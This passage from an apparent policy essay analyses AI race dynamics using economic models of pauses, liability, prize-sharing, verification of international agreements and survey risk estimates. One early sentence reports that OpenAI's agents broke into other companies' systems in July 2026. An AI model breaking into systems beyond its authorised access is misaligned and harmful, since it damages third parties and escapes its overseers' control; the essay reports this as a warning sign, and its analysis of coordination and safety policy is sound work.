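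The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. If your system would carry a 10% risk and your rival's 30%, you have an even stronger reason to be first. If your system is the riskier one, you have a reason to let your rival win, but hardly anybody who runs an AI company thinks they are the reckless one, which is Grace's point about Bob.

Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that stop short of extinction, won't deter anyone either. The events of 2026 only partly support this. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, Sam Altman paused some training, and employees across the industry asked for ways to pace development. But the leading companies have kept releasing stronger models.

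Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the winner share the prize, which weakens the reason to deploy first. If the winner had to hand over 40%, the payoffs before counting the disaster would be 60 and 40, and the advantage of being first would shrink from 100 to 20. The other is private liability, a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to equal the disaster's total cost to both players, twice what each suffers.

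Prize-sharing seems the more practical of the two, at least between companies, since governments already know how to tax profits. It is harder to see how countries would share military supremacy. Liability couldn't be enforced after an extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate. Tan replies that a developer can't know in advance whether a failure will be survivable, so the threat of paying for survivable failures should discourage both kinds. This is reasonable for companies that could pay. But if a billion dollars in damages would bankrupt a company, the threat of larger damages wouldn't deter it any further.

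### When a higher estimate would change behaviour

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms may never stop even though both would like to.

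Each firm earns more as its technology advances, but pushing the frontier risks a disaster that ends all profits for good. A firm that stops keeps its existing technology and can't start again. The risk disappears only when both have stopped. Ignoring any further progress by its rival, a firm compares the rate at which further development raises its profits with the rate at which it brings disaster:

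continue if profit growth per year > disaster risk per year

If the whole of ESPAI's 16.2% risk fell within five years of dangerous development, it would be about 3.5% a year, and a firm whose profits grew faster than that would carry on. If the median risk of 5% were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.05% a year, which would hardly deter anyone. In this model, a firm loses only its future profits in a catastrophe, however many people die. So although the calculation explains how a company might behave, it doesn't show how much risk society should accept.

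Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each observes the other perfectly, they race only a limited distance before stopping, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, each would rather stop second, so that it doesn't fall behind a rival that keeps going. If the delay is very long, both may race until disaster is certain.

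The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, they always race to ruin. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, they are very likely to stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

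This limits what another survey could achieve. Suppose the next ESPAI reported a median risk of 20%. A company that expected its rivals to carry on would have no new reason to stop, since stopping would not protect it from a disaster its rivals caused. The same figure could matter a great deal to a legislature that can bind every company, or to two governments considering inspections, if each knew the other had seen it.

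It also helps explain why the leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster, which many people find hypocritical. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for regulation needn't be public-spirited, because a rule that binds everyone lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind. An executive who believes the 16.2% figure can want such a rule and still keep racing until it exists.

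## What do the timelines imply for pace and for agreements?

ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI assumes that science continues without major disruption, so it isn't an estimate of when HLMI would arrive if governments slowed AI down. In economic models, two rivals who paused together for two years could remove most of the danger, provided safety research makes good use of the time. But cheating becomes easier the longer a pause lasts. These models start from a 75–80% risk of catastrophe, and an agreement is harder to justify if the risk is ESPAI's 5% or 16.2%.

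### Dates under a slowdown

How much a slowdown would delay HLMI depends on what slows down. A simple guess is that halving the pace doubles the remaining time. If HLMI is 20 years away in 2027, it would then arrive in 2067.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Gan's scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project. If a lab uses 7.7% of its computing power to make models more capable, instead of 50%, the period lasts 30 months. This 85% cut in the share adds only two thirds to the time because the lab's total computing power doubles every six months and research speed depends on the square root of the computing power behind it.

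Short timelines strengthen the case for slowing down, because they leave less time for safety research, but they also leave less time to set up the inspections that an agreement would need. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. That schedule is early enough if HLMI arrives around 2047, but the same group's November forecasts put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, two years before the agreement.

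Short timelines also make a small lead seem more valuable. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up so much that the leading lab covers the second half of the distance in the last three months. A rival on the same path but six months behind would have covered only about 30% of the distance when the leader finished, compared with two thirds if progress were steady. A government that expects very capable AI in 2027 therefore has more reason to slow down but is also more tempted to keep going.

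### From monthly danger to total risk

To compare a fast path with a slow one, we need to know when the danger occurs. Economists describe this with a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is below 12% because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months went well.

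| Probability of catastrophe | Accumulated hazard *H* | Probability if *H* is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (ESPAI median) | 0.051 | 2.5% |
| 16.2% (ESPAI mean) | 0.177 | 8.5% |
| 75% (Gan's scenario at full speed) | 1.386 | 50% |

Gan divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain capability in use, so it grows with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how much capability increases, however long that takes. Safety research reduces both kinds. In symbols, the hazard at any moment is

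[state hazard + step hazard × pace] × e^(−S)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down halves the step hazard per month, say, but doubles the number of months, so the total stays the same. Meanwhile the state hazard has longer to accumulate.

Suppose that reaching HLMI involves a total step hazard of 0.1, and that the models in use along the way add 0.01 a year. If it takes ten years, *H* is 0.2 and the risk is 18%. If it takes twenty years and nobody learns anything about safety, *H* is 0.3 and the risk is 26%. If the extra decade of research halves the hazard throughout, the risk is 14%, so slowing down lowers the risk in this example only because of the research.

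The same is true in Gan's scenario. If safety research were useless, the cut to 7.7% of computing power would *raise* the risk from 75% to about 80%. If the research were as productive as the scenario assumes, a lab that paused for a year at the start and moved the freed computing power into safety would reduce the risk to 15%. Later pauses help less because the current model is already dangerous and less of the risk lies ahead. At the usual level of safety research, a pause is no longer worthwhile after about month 16 of the 18.

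An early pause is the one exception to the rule that time without learning doesn't help. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab can afterwards pass through the dangerous levels faster. In the scenario, this alone cuts the risk by almost five points. But this assumes that a fast jump in capability is no more dangerous than a slow one, which many people who worry about AI would dispute.

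How productive safety research has to be depends on what a regulator promises. Gan considers a regulator that promises to limit the monthly hazard from each of three companies to about 1.6% and any delay to one year. Meeting the hazard limit requires safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving its hazard 5.8 times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, so no policy can meet both limits if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Gan found a policy that meets both if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, but customers would lose 13% of the value of their AI services over five years.

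Nobody has measured how much danger an extra year of safety research would remove, and ESPAI has no question about it. The answers would be guesses too, but they would be more useful for judging the value of a slowdown than another estimate of the total risk.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, a follower six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas gradually run out, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

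Now suppose both countries pause for 36 months and continue only their safety research. The gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips. The later in the pause the follower starts a secret programme, the faster it can catch up, and the less time the leader has to discover it and respond. The countries can compensate with more inspections, but these cost money.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The shorter the time available for catching the cheat, the more monitoring this takes:

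| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing, so neither would agree to continue. Month 18.9 is therefore the latest workable review date. If monitoring costs half as much, the date moves to month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, and checking that it does, moves the date to month 25.5. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

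A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

A joint pause could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophe, from 80% if both countries race to 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. But a 36-month pause would run past month 18.9, so at the original monitoring cost it would probably break down halfway through. A 24-month pause looks more feasible because, from about month 16.5, a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up with the leader before the planned restart.

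However, these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. This assumption affects the risk more than the length of the pause does. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 79% after a 24-month pause, compared with 99% for a race.

### Starting from a survey figure instead

The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, whose members are unusually worried. ESPAI's figures also cover a longer period, and futures without a race, so neither 5% nor 16.2% is really an estimate of the same thing. Still, we can see what happens if the hazard in every part of Gan's model shrinks by the same factor:

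| | Gan's scenario | If racing carries a 16.2% risk | If racing carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month joint pause | 27% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 24-month joint pause | 7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

The relative benefit still holds, and the first year of delay is still the most valuable. But a third year lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points in Gan's scenario and by only about 0.15 points for someone who starts with a 5% risk. To justify that third year, that person would need to think a year's delay has very small downsides.

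Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a similar pattern for a lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. This lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. The hazard roughly halves in both cases, but for the same loss of services, the risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. The minimum productivity of 57% also stays the same when Gan reruns the first model with a risk of 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because the limit on the monthly hazard tightens in proportion.

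Month 18.9 does not survive. Gan's agreement model uses its own, milder risks of 10% if both countries cooperate, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. If we scale these down so that racing carries ESPAI's risk, and keep everything else, we get:

| Risk if both race | Each country's gain from cooperating | Catch-up time needed for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.50 | 6.9 months |
| 16.2% | 0.96 | 21.5 months |
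| 5% | 0.71 | 39.6 months |

With either survey figure, the two countries would never sign, because a secret programme needs only 12 months to catch up at the start. They would gain less from avoiding a race, so they would pay for fewer inspections, and successful cheating would be more attractive because it would be less likely to end in disaster. For them to sign, monitoring would have to cost about half what Gan assumes if the risk is 16.2%, and less than a third if it is 5%. The monitoring cost is invented, so these fractions aren't predictions, but they show why cheap verification matters most to people who take the survey median seriously.

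A very high risk can undermine an agreement too. When racing carries the full 80% risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Gan finds that the agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable but before catching up becomes too quick. At every level of risk, a secret programme can catch up faster as computing power grows, so a visible lead gives false comfort.

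### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Two months after employees of the leading companies asked for tools to pace development, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

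The November follow-up is more specific, with five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay also covered by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

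In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair warning against reading survey estimates of risk as fixed odds.

Gan's numbers can be used to estimate roughly what a wait could achieve. In the scenario, a month of safety research at a lab's usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If development stopped completely for 60 to 90 days, the research done in that time would remove 16% to 23% of that hazard, and a risk of 16.2% would fall to 13% or 14%. Anthropic's 14 days would remove about 4% of the hazard. The real effect of a single wait would be smaller, because companies could carry on with their older models, but the wait would apply again to each new model.

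The closest rule in Gan's scenario makes researchers use an AI model from 21 months earlier. This lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But if a foreign rival keeps racing, the rule raises the combined risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, so the rival can catch up at the most dangerous stage. A wait of 60 to 90 days is far shorter and may not have this effect. Still, the scenario suggests that a law binding only American companies should take effect early, while models are still relatively safe, and that lawmakers should check how far behind the nearest rival is.

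Companies might sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms whose technology can advance beyond what safety research can handle. The firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the hazard is high, this pattern is stable and an all-out race isn't. At intermediate levels both are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. In that case, a shared belief about the danger could affect the result, even if it came from a survey.

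### Ending an agreement

Governments may be more willing to limit AI if they know how the limits will end. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looks at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

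Finke considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, with governments able to raise the cap in stages. He recommends an initial period of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. A fixed period is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to end on a certain date can stockpile chips and prepare plans for when it does. In Gan's model too, the lab has much more computing power after a pause than before it.

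A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need to be free to respond before a country outside the agreement could finish building one. But the right notice period may change while the agreement is in force. In Gan's scenario, a secret programme needs a year to catch up at the start of the pause but only about four months by month 32, so a country that waited for proof before giving notice could be too late.

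One of Finke's possible conditions for lifting the limits is expert consensus. A council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and governments would lift the limits if the agreement no longer made much difference. This comparison would be useful, and ESPAI does not include it. However, the estimates could depend on how the question was worded. ESPAI's median rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified loss of control as the cause, so a treaty with a threshold of 7% could end or continue depending on who drafted the question. Companies with billions at stake would also lobby over who sat on the council. Finke's alternative is to have the council judge whether researchers have solved particular technical problems. That would be harder to manipulate, but solving the listed problems might not make AI safe.

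### Could publishing forecasts make the race worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that better information can lead to worse decisions in a race.

In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

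For two teams and a μ of 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

It is safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind gains little on average from cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, but with a lead of 0.1 it has to drop to 0.1, which makes disaster 90% likely. With less enmity, public information can be slightly safer than private information, as in the right-hand column.

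The most capable team always wins in this model, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If *k* is a country's capability minus its safety, country 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk₁*) / [e^(*mk₁*) + e^(*mk₂*)]

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, country 1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20.

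When countries learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut back drastically on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition has the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so making capabilities public usually reduces the risk compared with each country knowing only its own. They mention the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

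It is hard to say which case AI is in. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because everyone knows how to turn resources into progress. This fits a race to train larger versions of current models. If AGI needs a new idea, luck will matter more and openness should be safer.

Both models concern information about who is ahead. ESPAI provides none, because its questions cover the whole world and name no company or country. A published date of 2047 therefore can't trigger the effect in either model. A much earlier date might still encourage racing in another way, by making today's leads look decisive. Benchmark scores for named AI systems are much closer to the information in these models, and so are announcements like Anthropic's six-week delay, which could either reassure competitors or show them a chance to catch up.

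If each side learns from risk estimates that the other also fears a catastrophe, both have more reason to expect restraint, as in the stag hunt. Neither information model includes this effect, because its teams already know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Publishing what American and Chinese researchers think of the danger therefore seems safer than publishing how close the race between their laboratories is.

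Inspectors would still have to learn about each side's capabilities, because an agreement can't work if neither side can see what the other is building. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder. But information about capabilities is more dangerous between bitter rivals, so governments may do better to agree on a response to cheating before they open their data centres. That way, a government that discovers its rival is close would call for an inspection instead of speeding up its own work.
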